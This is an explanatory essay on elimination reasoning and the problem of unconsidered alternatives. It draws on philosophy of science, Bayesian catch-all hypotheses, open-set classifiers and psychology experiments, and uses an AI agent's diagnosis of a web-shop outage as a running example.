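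Dellsén bases his own account on the reception of Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. Between 1815 and 1818 Fresnel proposed that light is a wave that oscillates at right angles to its direction of travel. The theory predicted a bright spot in the middle of an opaque disc's shadow, and François Arago confirmed it. Newton's particle theory, which was dominant at the time, could not explain the spot. The British physicist David Brewster admitted that Fresnel's theory was superior to Newton's, but would adopt it "only as a temporary auxiliary", partly because it didn't explain why certain gases absorb some wavelengths but not others. Leading physicists came to accept the theory in the late 1820s and early 1830s, and by the early 1840s almost all of them had.

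Dellsén calls what happened in the meantime explanatory consolidation. Suppose that H is the best explanation anyone has proposed. Either no better explanation exists, or one exists that nobody has thought of. Further evidence that H explains can gradually make the first possibility more plausible, because any rival would have to explain that evidence too. For example, when astronomers observed the bending of starlight during the eclipse of 1919, it became harder to devise an alternative to general relativity. Repeated failure to find a better explanation can have the same effect. H is good enough once the best explanation of why nobody has proposed a better one is clearly that none exists.

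McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, likewise argues that philosophers have defended elimination with too narrow a conception of evidence, and so have tended to justify it only as a useful heuristic. But a failed search for alternatives is informative only if the searchers could have found them. In Stanford's cases, capable scientists did not think of the better theory, which bears directly on how much such a search is worth. The wave theory of light had been established for decades when Einstein's quanta conflicted with it. Dellsén counts the wave theory as still accepted in a modified form, and admits that consolidation is highly fallible.

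When several good explanations remain, Dellsén suggests believing only what they have in common. Biologists have not settled whether life began with RNA, but they can infer that it began with some nucleic acid, because the leading alternatives also start from one. The same caution can help when only one explanation remains, because a less specific version of it may be true even if the explanation itself is false.

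### Davey's reformulation

Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, agrees that the usual rule fails but thinks a better one avoids the objection. In his example, someone wakes up to a mess in the kitchen and immediately blames the roommate they have quarrelled with. In their anger, it doesn't occur to them that the other roommate could have made it. The accusation is plausible and they have thought of no rival explanation, so the usual rule would allow them to believe it. Requiring a minimum number of candidates wouldn't help, because an angry person might think of seven explanations before the one that matters.

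Davey's remedy is to count an explanation as available if the reasoner could easily get it, by calming down, asking a nearby expert or opening a textbook. This deals with carelessness, but not with ignorance that even experts share. Suppose someone searches for Bigfoot in a forest that nobody knows much about, by day and night, in different seasons and with hidden cameras, and finds nothing. The best easily available explanation is that Bigfoot does not exist there. But the searcher can't rule out that some of the forest's animals are extraordinarily good at hiding, or that most of the habitable area is still unexplored.

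Davey therefore allows a reasoner to believe H only if they are justified in believing two things:

1. H is the best of all easily available explanations.
2. H would remain the best if scientific inquiry were to continue freely.

The word "freely" is there because a dictator who bans research could also keep a theory in first place.

The second condition seems to demand knowledge of theories that don't yet exist. Davey replies that a test can count against explanations nobody has thought of, and takes an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A detective who learns that a killer was under six feet tall can rule out everyone taller without listing them. Jean Perrin used the same strategy when he studied the jittering of small particles in a liquid, known as Brownian motion. If anything outside the liquid had caused the jittering, the particles would have moved in a coordinated pattern.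 Perrin found no coordination, which counted against all external causes, including unknown ones. So a reasoner can't test the catch-all as a whole, but can sometimes rule out a large part of it with one observation.

With the second condition in place, bad lots no longer refute the rule, because a reasoner with a bad lot doesn't meet the rule's conditions. But the rule may then add very little. Davey concedes that evidence strong enough to show that H will stay ahead may already establish H without any inference to the best explanation, and he leaves open whether this objection is fatal. This possible redundancy is hardly a drawback for elimination, since the rule requires a reasoner to justify the completeness assumption instead of taking it for granted.

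### Bird's defence and the Semmelweis case

Bird defends the stronger claim that elimination can produce knowledge. His "Holmesian inference" has the same form as the agent's argument about the outage. It has three conditions, which Bird calls *Determinism* (the fact has an explanation), *Selection* (only the listed hypotheses could explain it) and *Falsification* (the evidence refutes all but one of them). A reasoner who knows that all three hold can know that the remaining hypothesis is true.

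Selection is the hardest condition to satisfy. Bird argues that it does not require a reasoner to consider everything logically possible. Just before the 2008 American presidential election, it was true that either McCain or Obama could win and that Ralph Nader could not, even though a Nader victory was logically possible. Likewise, a list of explanations is complete if it leaves out only remote possibilities. A reasoner can then know that the list is complete without being able to refute every conceivable alternative.

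This answers the sceptic who demands certainty, but it helps an investigator less. Whether an omitted explanation is remote depends on facts the investigator may not know. Two people with equally good evidence and equally long lists of explanations could differ in what they know, because only one of them works where nothing else could easily have gone wrong.

Bird's main example is the search for the cause of childbed fever in Vienna. He distinguishes two questions that Ignaz Semmelweis treated as one: why the fever existed at all, and why it was more common in the ward where medical students trained than in the one staffed by midwives. The second question is much easier to answer by elimination, because a factor that both wards share can't explain a difference between them. Semmelweis could therefore rule out the climate and epidemic influences. He could also rule out overcrowding, since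 the midwives' ward was more crowded.

Rough examinations by the students were also an unlikely cause. Childbirth itself was far more traumatic, and the midwives were not gentle either, so the examinations differed too little between the wards to explain a threefold difference in deaths. That left the priest and the women's position during delivery. Rerouting the priest did not reduce deaths, and neither did having the women deliver on their sides instead of their backs.

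All five initial candidates had now failed. If Semmelweis had stopped after ruling out four, he would have blamed the women's position, or whichever candidate he had left until last. He discovered that his list didn't include the real cause only because he tested every item on it.

Semmelweis found the missing explanation after an accident in 1847. His colleague Jakob Kolletschka was wounded during a post-mortem examination and died with the same symptoms and lesions as the women in the wards. Bird thinks this death mattered chiefly because it drew attention to the students' work on corpses, a difference between the wards that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, though many accounts treat it as key evidence for Semmelweis's theory. Semmelweis then imposed hand-washing, which almost closed the gap in death rates between the wards.

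Bird concedes that the six hypotheses did not meet the Selection condition, since the wards could have differed in other ways. Eliminating the first five made infection by the students likely, and the hand-washing experiment established it. A controlled experiment like this excludes the other explanations at once, including any that nobody has thought of, and Bird counts it as a special case of Holmesian inference. This preserves his claim that elimination can give knowledge, but the knowledge in this example comes from an intervention rather than from ruling out listed hypotheses one by one.

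Semmelweis's conclusion also explains only the difference between the wards. He went on to claim that decaying matter caused every case of the fever, and said that the women who died in the midwives' ward had infected themselves. If such infections were unavoidable, they should have been about as common among women who gave birth at home. But about 0.5% of the women who gave birth at home died, compared with more than 3% in the midwives' ward. Bird suggests that Semmelweis failed to persuade his colleagues partly because he defended this broader theory as firmly as the conclusion he had established.

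Statistical evidence makes elimination harder still, because it usually makes a hypothesis less likely without contradicting it. Using examples from molecular evolutionary biology, Forber (2011) argues in *Reconceiving Eliminative Inference* that deductive elimination still has an important role, because it helps to frame the testing problem and so determines the context in which scientists evaluate the statistics. On this view, ruling out candidates prepares a test of those that remain but does not replace it. The Vienna case fits this account well. The failed candidates helped to show what kind of difference Semmelweis should look for, and hand-washing then tested the one he found.

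### What to do with one survivor

The agent that investigated the web shop had ruled out the release, the traffic and the network, which left the database. Van Fraassen would ask what reason it had, besides those three rejections, to think that the true cause was probably among the four. Stanford would ask how often people who diagnose such failures think of the real cause at all. For a routine fault in a familiar system, they may do so often enough to support the agent's conclusion.

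Lipton would give the agent some credit for drawing on well-tested engineering knowledge. Schupbach would find no fault with the form of its reasoning, but would leave the agent to make sure the list of possible causes was good. Neither view justifies reporting the database as the cause before someone has checked that list.

On Dellsén's view, the agent should adopt a database fault as its working hypothesis. It should then look for further facts that the fault would explain, such as slow queries just before the outage, and keep trying to think of other causes. Davey's conditions require the agent to check every source it can easily consult, including the operator and the manual, and to have reason to expect that further logs would not favor another cause over the database.

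On Bird's account, the agent can know that the database was at fault if no cause missing from its list could easily have taken the shop down. An expired certificate could easily have done so, so the agent doesn't know this yet. It could intervene, as Semmelweis did, by switching the shop to a standby database and changing nothing else. If the shop came back at once, and did so again each time the agent repeated the switch, the operator would have direct evidence that the database was at fault.

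## How probabilities change when the true answer may be missing

The agent can give each possible cause a probability and revise the probabilities after every test, rather than simply accepting or rejecting a database fault. The completeness assumption then becomes a single term in a formula, so we can calculate how much the conclusion depends on it.

### Bayes' rule with a closed list and with an open one

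Bayes' rule combines two numbers for each hypothesis. The prior is its probability before the evidence comes in, and the likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. As before, A, B, C and D stand for the release, the traffic, the network and the database, and E for the catch-all, that the cause is something else. Let R stand for the results of the agent's tests: no release in the log, no unusual load and an answered ping. If the list is closed, the probability of a database fault given these results is

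P(D | R) = P(R | D) P(D) / [P(R | A) P(A) + P(R | B) P(B) + P(R | C) P(C) + P(R | D) P(D)].

The denominator adds up likelihood times prior for every candidate, which makes the final probabilities sum to 1. With an open list, the sum has one more term:

P(D | R) = P(R | D) P(D) / [P(R | A) P(A) + P(R | B) P(B) + P(R | C) P(C) + P(R | D) P(D) + **P(R | E) P(E)**].

Dropping the catch-all deletes the term in bold, which is never negative, so the probability of D can rise but can't fall. The encyclopedia article *Inductive Logic* therefore treats the closed-list figure as an upper bound. The open-list figure equals the closed-list figure multiplied by the probability, given the results, that the list contains the true cause.

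This bound is more useful for rejecting a candidate than for accepting one. If a candidate's probability is close to 0 on the closed list, it is close to 0 on the open list too. But a candidate with a probability of 1 on the closed list can still be improbable on the open list, because a cause nobody has considered may explain the evidence better.

### The outage in numbers

Suppose the shop goes down and, before any test, the agent gives the release a probability of 0.40, the traffic 0.30, the network 0.15, the database 0.05 and the catch-all 0.10. Suppose also, for simplicity, that exactly one of these is the cause (a joint cause would need its own entry). The agent then rules out the first three with certainty, one at a time.

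| Ruled out so far | Database, closed list | Database, open list | Something else, open list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Release | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Release and traffic | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Release, traffic and network | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With the closed list, the answered ping raises the probability that the database is at fault from 0.25 to 1. With the open list, that probability ends at 0.05/0.15, or one third, so a report that blames the database is twice as likely to be wrong as right.

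Each elimination raises the probabilities of the database and the catch-all by the same factor, so an unlisted cause stays twice as probable as the database. If the agent had instead ruled out the traffic, the network and the database, the release would have had a probability of 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. With perfect tests, the survivor's final probability depends on how probable it was at the start compared with the catch-all. The catch-all's starting probability of 0.10 is a guess. People tend to set such figures too low, but records of past outages can sometimes supply a better one.

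The result of one third also assumes that the evidence is equally likely under a database fault and under the catch-all. If the evidence is instead r times as likely under the catch-all as under a database fault, the probability of a database fault is 1/(1 + 2r).

The ping shows how r can vary. A database server that has crashed completely doesn't answer a ping, so if half of all database faults are such crashes, the likelihood under D is 0.5. If every unlisted cause, like an expired certificate, left all three tests clean, r would then be 2 and the probability of a database fault would fall to 0.20. But if nine in ten unlisted causes were power failures that also stopped the server from answering, and a database fault never affected the ping, r would be 0.1 and the probability would rise to 0.83.

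### When the tests can miss a real cause

Now suppose each of the three tests misses a real cause 10% of the time but never raises a false alarm. If the release caused the outage, there is a 10% chance that the agent finds nothing wrong with it. If the cause was a database fault or falls under the catch-all, all three tests are still certain to find nothing.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Open list | Closed list |
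|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Traffic | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Network | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Database | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.43 | not listed |

The probability of the database, the one remaining cause, falls to about 0.21, and the probability of the catch-all is about 0.43. The three "eliminated" causes have a combined probability of about 0.36, and the release alone is nearly as probable as the database. Even if the list is complete, the probability of the database is only 0.37, so imperfect tests alone are enough to undermine the agent's conclusion.

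The agent could repeat the tests. If the second round's errors were independent of the first's, another set of clean results would lower the combined probability of the eliminated causes to about 0.05 and raise the database's to 0.32. Further rounds would bring the database's probability closer to one third but never above it. But the errors may not be independent, since an agent that searched the log for the wrong day may search the same day again.

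To raise the probability of a database fault above one third, the agent needs evidence that distinguishes it from the catch-all. Suppose that slow queries come before 90% of outages caused by the database and 10% of all others. If the agent finds slow queries after its first round of imperfect tests, the probability of a database fault rises from 0.21 to 0.71, which is higher than any number of repeated eliminations could raise it. But the calculation applies the 10% figure to causes that the agent can't name, and it is hard to see where that figure would come from.

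### How likely is the evidence under "something else"?

An engineer who knows how databases fail can estimate how often a database fault would leave the ping working. "Something else" has no single mechanism to reason about, because it covers expired certificates, full disks, attacks and causes that nobody has thought of. Its likelihood is an average over all these causes, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody can calculate that average without knowing what the causes are. *Inductive Logic* concludes that we can almost never determine such likelihoods.

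In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard's 105th Birthday* (2020), the statistician George Barnard argued that probabilities sum to 1 only if we take every possibility into account, and that we can never list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Leonard Savage, also a statistician, replied that we can always complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the likelihood of the data under this hypothesis would be particularly vague, but thought the method workable if one could believe in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable. Barnard answered that we do not know the probability that a penny would come up heads given "something else".

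The likelihood must lie between 0 and 1. If the eliminations are perfect, the catch-all's prior is 0.10, and a database fault was sure to produce the test results, then the probability of a database fault is between one third and 1. That range is too wide to settle what the operator should do, and it has no useful lower limit if the catch-all's prior is also unknown.

Savage's condition is also too weak. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows that a tiny prior isn't always a reason to leave a hypothesis out. In its example, an urn holds 10¹⁵ balls, and 26 theories describe how they are labeled. Theory A has a prior of about one half, theory B about one quarter, and so on down to theory Z, at about one in 67 million. Under theory A, every ball is marked "A" except one marked "Z". Theories B through Y follow the same pattern with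 their own letters, while under theory Z every ball is marked "Z".

Someone draws a ball marked "Z". A statistician who had left out the last three theories, whose priors add up to about one in ten million, would still give theory A a probability of about one half. Including them lowers A's probability to less than one in a million and makes Z almost certain. According to Fitelson and Thomason, we can ignore very improbable or unknown theories only if we are certain that no unknown theory explains the evidence, or if at least one known theory makes the evidence reasonably likely.

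An investigator should therefore suspect that the true answer is missing when every candidate on the list makes the evidence very unlikely. That sign is absent in the outage, because a database fault fits the clean test results well. The catch-all matters there because it was more probable than a database fault from the start.

Dennis Lindley, another participant in the 1962 discussion, saw no difficulty. For him, a probability calculated from a list only compares the hypotheses on that list, assuming nothing is missing, and if someone thinks of a new one tomorrow, we add it. This is a correct reading of the closed formula. But Egon Pearson suggested that people start out knowing their probabilities are conditional, and "when you come to the answer you forget about it". Barnard added that two such probabilities may not be comparable. If one agent reports 0.9 after considering three causes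 and another reports 0.9 after considering thirty, an operator who sees only the two numbers can't tell which to act on.

### Ways around the missing likelihood

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed keeping the catch-all on the list but giving it no numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, adopt this idea and leave the likelihood open as well. If t is the catch-all's prior and x its likelihood, then after the three perfect eliminations the database has the probability

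0.056(1 − t) / [0.056(1 − t) + t x],

where 0.056 is its prior on the closed list. The formula is honest about what the agent doesn't know, but it gives no number until someone supplies t and x. The operator still has to decide whether to wake the database engineer.

If the catch-all has a probability, a newly proposed hypothesis can take its prior from that probability. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off". When the operator mentions the security certificate, the agent might give it 0.04 of the catch-all's 0.10. If an expired certificate would also leave the three tests clean, the database stays at 0.33, the certificate gets 0.27 and the remaining unlisted causes get 0.40. The agent can now test a specific cause by checking the certificate's expiry date, whereas it had no way to test "something else". Earman worried that each new theory would get a smaller share than the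 last, until a good theory started with a prior so low that it had little chance of recovering.

Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, avoids the catch-all by comparing only two hypotheses at a time:

P(D | R) / P(A | R) = [P(D) / P(A)] × [P(R | D) / P(R | A)].

When we take the ratio of two listed causes' probabilities, the denominators of Bayes' rule cancel, which removes the catch-all's likelihood from the calculation. With the imperfect tests, the database is 1.25 times as probable as the release (0.050 against 0.040), whatever we assume about unlisted causes. An agent can report this ratio without knowing whether its list is complete. But the operator wants to know whether the database is probably at fault, and Salmon acknowledges that such formulas do not evaluate an individual theory.

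In Salmon's own historical example, Brewster complained that the wave theory of light didn't explain absorption by gases, but the complaint applied equally to the particle theory. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong at this point. Physicists who considered only the ratio of the two theories' probabilities would have learned which theory was better supported, but not that both had serious problems.

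Other proposals model how beliefs should change when someone thinks of a new hypothesis. Bayes' rule alone can't do this. An agent that gives the database a probability of 1 will keep it there after any evidence the rule can process, and a hypothesis with a probability of 0 stays at 0. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore add a second rule. If the new hypothesis gets probability q, they multiply the probability of each old one by 1 − q, so the old probabilities stay in the same proportions.

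They illustrate it with a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of being contaminated if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this result was 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one. If she began with equal priors on a closed list of these two explanations, she should now assign a probability of 0.9999997 to the kitchen being careless.

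The inspector then realises that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even if she gives contamination a prior of only 1% and splits the rest equally between the two kitchens, its probability rises to about 98%. The careless kitchen is still over three million times as probable as the careful one, so her original comparison was correct. But she was nearly certain that the kitchen was careless only because she had not included contamination among the hypotheses.

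The second rule makes room for q but doesn't determine how large q should be. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest giving the new hypothesis a prior as though it had been on the list from the beginning, then applying the old evidence to it. They accept that the resulting probabilities still depend on the assumption that the current list contains the truth. Their model also doesn't specify when to start looking for a new hypothesis, although they suggest that surprising evidence could be a prompt. An agent using the model would know how to respond when the operator mentioned the certificate, but might never have thought to ask about it.

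### The same sum in an image classifier

Many AI systems divide by the total over a closed list whenever they classify something. An image classifier gives each class it knows a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores for K classes are o₁ to o_K, the probability of class j is

exp(o_j) / [exp(o₁) + … + exp(o_K)].

The denominator covers only the listed classes, as in the closed form of Bayes' rule, and makes their probabilities sum to 1. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) describes this as relying on the closed-world assumption. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) write the output as a probability given that the true class is one of the known ones. Their example is a diagnostic tool trained on five skin conditions, which may classify a sixth as one of the five.

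*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the simpler case of a model trained on cats and dogs, which implicitly assumes that no other classes exist. Suppose it scores a photograph of a horse 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", which softmax turns into a probability of 0.88 for "cat". A clear photograph of a cat might score 10 and 8, which also gives 0.88, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) reports that raw scores are better than softmax probabilities for rejecting unknown inputs, because softmax discards how large the scores were.

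If the score for "dog" drops from 0 to −3 while "cat" stays at 2, the probability of "cat" rises from 0.88 to 0.99, even though the picture looks no more like a cat than before. This is another case of elimination. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) suggests that elimination helps explain "fooling" images, which mean nothing to people but which a classifier labels with near certainty. The process that creates such an image can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others.

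Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. Bendale and Boult found that rejecting inputs whose highest softmax probability is low helps somewhat, but that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities. Training the classifier on an extra "other" class doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can collect examples of every kind of input the classifier might receive.

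Their alternative, OpenMax, works as follows:

1. For each class, it averages the score patterns of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. It measures how far those images lie from the average, and uses the largest distances to model what counts as unusually far.
3. For a new image, it reduces the scores of the top classes according to how far the image lies from their averages.
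4. It transfers the score it has removed to an extra class, "unknown", and calculates the probabilities over all the classes including this one.
5. It rejects the image if "unknown" comes first or if the winning probability is too low.

OpenMax thus checks both whether an image resembles the winning class and whether it resembles the other classes less. An investigator can do the same by comparing the outage with past database faults. Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, including 15,000 from unknown categories and 15,000 fooling images. It handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best rejection threshold, and 9,847 more than the unmodified network. But it often accepted unknown classes that closely resembled known ones, such as another species of shark. A special method may not be necessary. Bahavan and colleagues cite a later study, from 2022, in which well-trained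 ordinary classifiers matched or beat dedicated open-set methods.

A classifier can also include the catch-all term explicitly. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, study systems that, for example, match a face to a gallery of known people. The network represents each image as a point z on a sphere of many dimensions. If β is the prior probability that the person is not in the gallery, K the number of people in it and S the sphere's surface area, then

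P(unknown | z) = (β/S) / [((1 − β)/K) × (p(z | person 1) + … + p(z | person K)) + β/S].

This is the open form of Bayes' rule, with β as the catch-all's prior and 1/S as its likelihood. Erlygin and colleagues get this likelihood by assuming that unknown faces are spread evenly over the sphere. That assumption is workable for a surface of known size, but there is no comparable way to spread unknown causes evenly over everything that might appear in a server's logs.

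A high probability for "unknown" can still be misleading. A badly blurred photograph of someone in the gallery may land far from every known face, and the formula then gives a probability close to 1 that the person is a stranger. Erlygin and colleagues flag a rejection as doubtful when the image is too poor to point to any particular unknown person. The agent needs a similar check on its logs, since a corrupted record may match none of the listed causes even when one of them is the true cause.

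## Why lists of explanations come out too short

The agent that investigated the outage gave "something else" a starting probability of 0.10. This was a guess, and the final probability of a database fault depended heavily on it. Psychologists have found that people who make such guesses from an incomplete list usually guess far too low. Language models now write many of these lists, so it also matters how many explanations a model produces and whether readers notice what is missing.

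### The car that won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978. They gave students a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, for a car that won't start. The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief and "All Other Problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures that delayed a trip belonged to each branch.

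Other students got a pruned tree, with three of the six branches missing. "All Other Problems" now had to cover the missing branches too, so its share should have grown by the total share the first group had given those branches. The psychologists later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Group | Branches missing | Share given to "all other" | Share it should have had |
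|---|---|---|---|
| Students | none | 7.8% | – |
| Students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | none | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

When the starting system, ignition and mischief were left off the list, the share that students assigned to "all other" should have grown sixfold, but it did not quite double. They assigned most of the difference to the branches still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. The instructions had stated that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so a general warning of this kind is not enough.

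Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics did a little better, giving "all other" about half the share it should have had, while the students gave it only about a third. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference may be due to chance.

The last column shows the estimates people would have given if removing a branch had not changed how likely they thought it was. It does not count real breakdowns, so part of the gap may exist because the students who saw the full tree overrated the branches it named. Either way, the estimates depended on which branches were shown. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures of every kind to be less likely. An engineer who leaves causes off a fault tree may therefore make the whole system look safer than it is.

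Errors of this size would matter in the outage. If the agent's 0.10 for "something else" were too low by the same factor as the students' 14.0%, the prior should have been about 0.33. After three perfect eliminations, the probability of a database fault would then be about one tenth instead of one third. Nobody knows whether the factor for cars also applies to web shops, but there is little reason to trust a guess of 0.10.

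### Why the missing causes get too little

In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo replicated the effect with managers, and proposed having people generate more causes as a remedy. Whether that is the right remedy depends on why the effect occurs. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability.** People judge how common a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a branch on the page brings its causes to mind.
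- **Ambiguity.** Some causes fit under several headings. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system may count a corroded cable as a battery problem, which shrinks "all other" without any mistake about how common corroded cables are.
- **Credibility.** People may assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important.

Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, and they observed how people generated causes separately from how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to estimates made with fault trees, and any ambiguity that a tree's designer could not remove added to the error. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, although the participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like.

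If this holds for lists written by an AI, telling users to distrust the AI will not help much. Users underrate the missing causes because they can't think of them, and the 1988 remedy addresses that directly. But it works only for causes that people can think of with some effort. An operator who has never seen a security certificate expire may try hard and still not think of that cause.

### Support theory

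The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a general account of such judgments in *Support Theory* (1994). They attach judged probabilities to descriptions of events, whereas in ordinary probability theory an event has one probability however we describe it. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of "death due to an accident" and a longer description that mentions traffic accidents, drowning, electrocution and any other accident. Both cover the same deaths, but people generally judge the longer description to be more probable.

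In the theory, each description H has a support s(H), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone weighs H against an alternative K, the judged probability of H is

s(H) / [s(H) + s(K)].

If K is a vague description such as "some other cause", and K₁ to Kₙ are specific descriptions that together cover the same possibilities, the theory adds that

s(K) ≤ s(K₁) + … + s(Kₙ).

Suppose an operator, going by an impression of the evidence, gives "a database fault" and "some other cause" a support of 2 each, and so judges the probability of a database fault to be one half. A colleague then points out that other causes include an expired certificate, a full disk and an attack. If the operator gives each of these a support of 2, the alternatives now have a total of 6, and the judged probability of a database fault falls to one quarter, even though the operator has learned nothing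 new about the outage.

Redelmeier and colleagues tested the theory by asking 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman who had had pain in the lower right of her abdomen for 12 hours. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". For the other half, the list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew the patient had only one condition.

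The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%, counting the three extra diagnoses and what remained of "none of the above". The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one. One of the extra diagnoses, appendicitis, is a classic cause of pain in that place, and any of these doctors would have known it. So people can give even a familiar possibility too little weight when nobody names it.

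The wording can also affect medical decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. They told all the students that many diagnoses were possible, but named only sinusitis to half of them, and sinusitis and four more serious conditions to the rest. Of the students who read the shorter version, 20% thought a head scan was advisable, compared with 32% of those who read the longer one.

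Longer lists don't always produce better estimates, because naming a possibility raises its judged probability whether or not it was too low before. In another of the experiments, 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each judged the probability of just one outcome: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving it, survival for between one and ten years, or survival beyond ten years. The four averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Each average was also higher than that outcome's frequency in the medical literature.

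People overestimate the probability of a named outcome when several others share a vague label. Being asked about an outcome isn't enough to make them overestimate it. When 149 medical students judged the same patient's chances, half estimated the probability of surviving the hospital stay and half that of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%, as the theory predicts for two complementary descriptions. To avoid this bias, Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described at similar levels of detail. A report that compares "a database fault" with "other causes" doesn't do this, so it favours the database.

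### Giving doctors suggestions early

If people underrate possibilities that nobody names, a computer could help by naming more of them. For doctors, the best time may be the start of a consultation, because they form one or a few hypotheses within seconds, and these guide their questions. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that three earlier studies tried this with family doctors. Two used written cases, one in the UK and one in Greece, and the third used actors as patients. In all three, a list of diagnoses at the start improved accuracy without significantly lengthening the consultation or increasing the number of tests.

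Kourtidis and colleagues wanted to know why such lists help. They expected a list to make doctors less certain of their initial diagnosis, and so more willing to change it. In their first experiment, 194 family doctors each read two cases, one of chest pain and one of breathlessness. The doctors wrote down a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. For one case, they then had to spend at least ten seconds on a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses. Finally, they read further findings that fitted the obvious diagnosis but could also point to a different one.

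The list made little difference. Doctors' certainty about their initial diagnosis fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it, and they changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with it and 47% without. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and doctors ordered almost the same number of tests either way. Their initial certainty had a clearer effect, as more certain doctors were less likely to change their minds. Across three experiments, confident doctors also searched less and interpreted new information with more bias.

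The list may have had less effect because these doctors had already committed themselves in writing before they saw it. Kourtidis and colleagues also suggest that a doctor who finds their own diagnosis on the list may take this as confirmation and become more confident. An operator who already suspects the database could react the same way when an AI lists a database fault, even though the AI lists it only as a possibility.

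### How many explanations a language model produces

A computer can suggest only the explanations on its own list, and increasingly a language model writes that list. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 60 papers on abduction in language models and divides the task into generating hypotheses and selecting the best of them. It traces much of the field's confusion to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who gave abduction its logical form and described it both as forming a hypothesis and as choosing one. AI researchers have used the word just as loosely. In some benchmarks the model writes an explanation, and in others it picks one from a set. A benchmark that supplies the set can't show whether the model's own list would have been too short.

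*GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the generating stage directly. It starts from the premise that many hypotheses can fit the same observations. Suppose a rule turns 1, 10 and 100 each into 1. The rule might reverse the digits, divide the number by itself or always give 1. All three fit, so checking them against these observations eliminates none of them. An input of 12 would separate reversal, which gives 21, from the other two, which give 1. An input of 0 would then separate division, which is undefined there, from the constant rule.

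GEAR uses puzzles of this sort from four existing benchmarks, so that a model can write each hypothesis as a program and a computer can check it. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model sees a few observations and proposes a hypothesis.
2. It then sees its earlier hypotheses and has to propose a new one that also fits.
3. This continues until it has failed three times, by writing a program that doesn't run, contradicting an observation or repeating itself.

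He and colleagues count how many hypotheses fit the observations, how widely each one applies and how much they differ from one another. They measure difference by predictions, because two hypotheses can mean the same thing in different words. Suppose one hypothesis predicts 1, 2 and 3 for three inputs, and another predicts 1, 2 and 2. That makes four distinct predictions for three inputs, or 1.33 per input. Two restatements of one idea would score 1, and two hypotheses that disagreed on every input would score 2. An operator could apply the same test to a list of causes by asking which observation would distinguish one entry from another. "Database overload" and "slow database" may be a single candidate.

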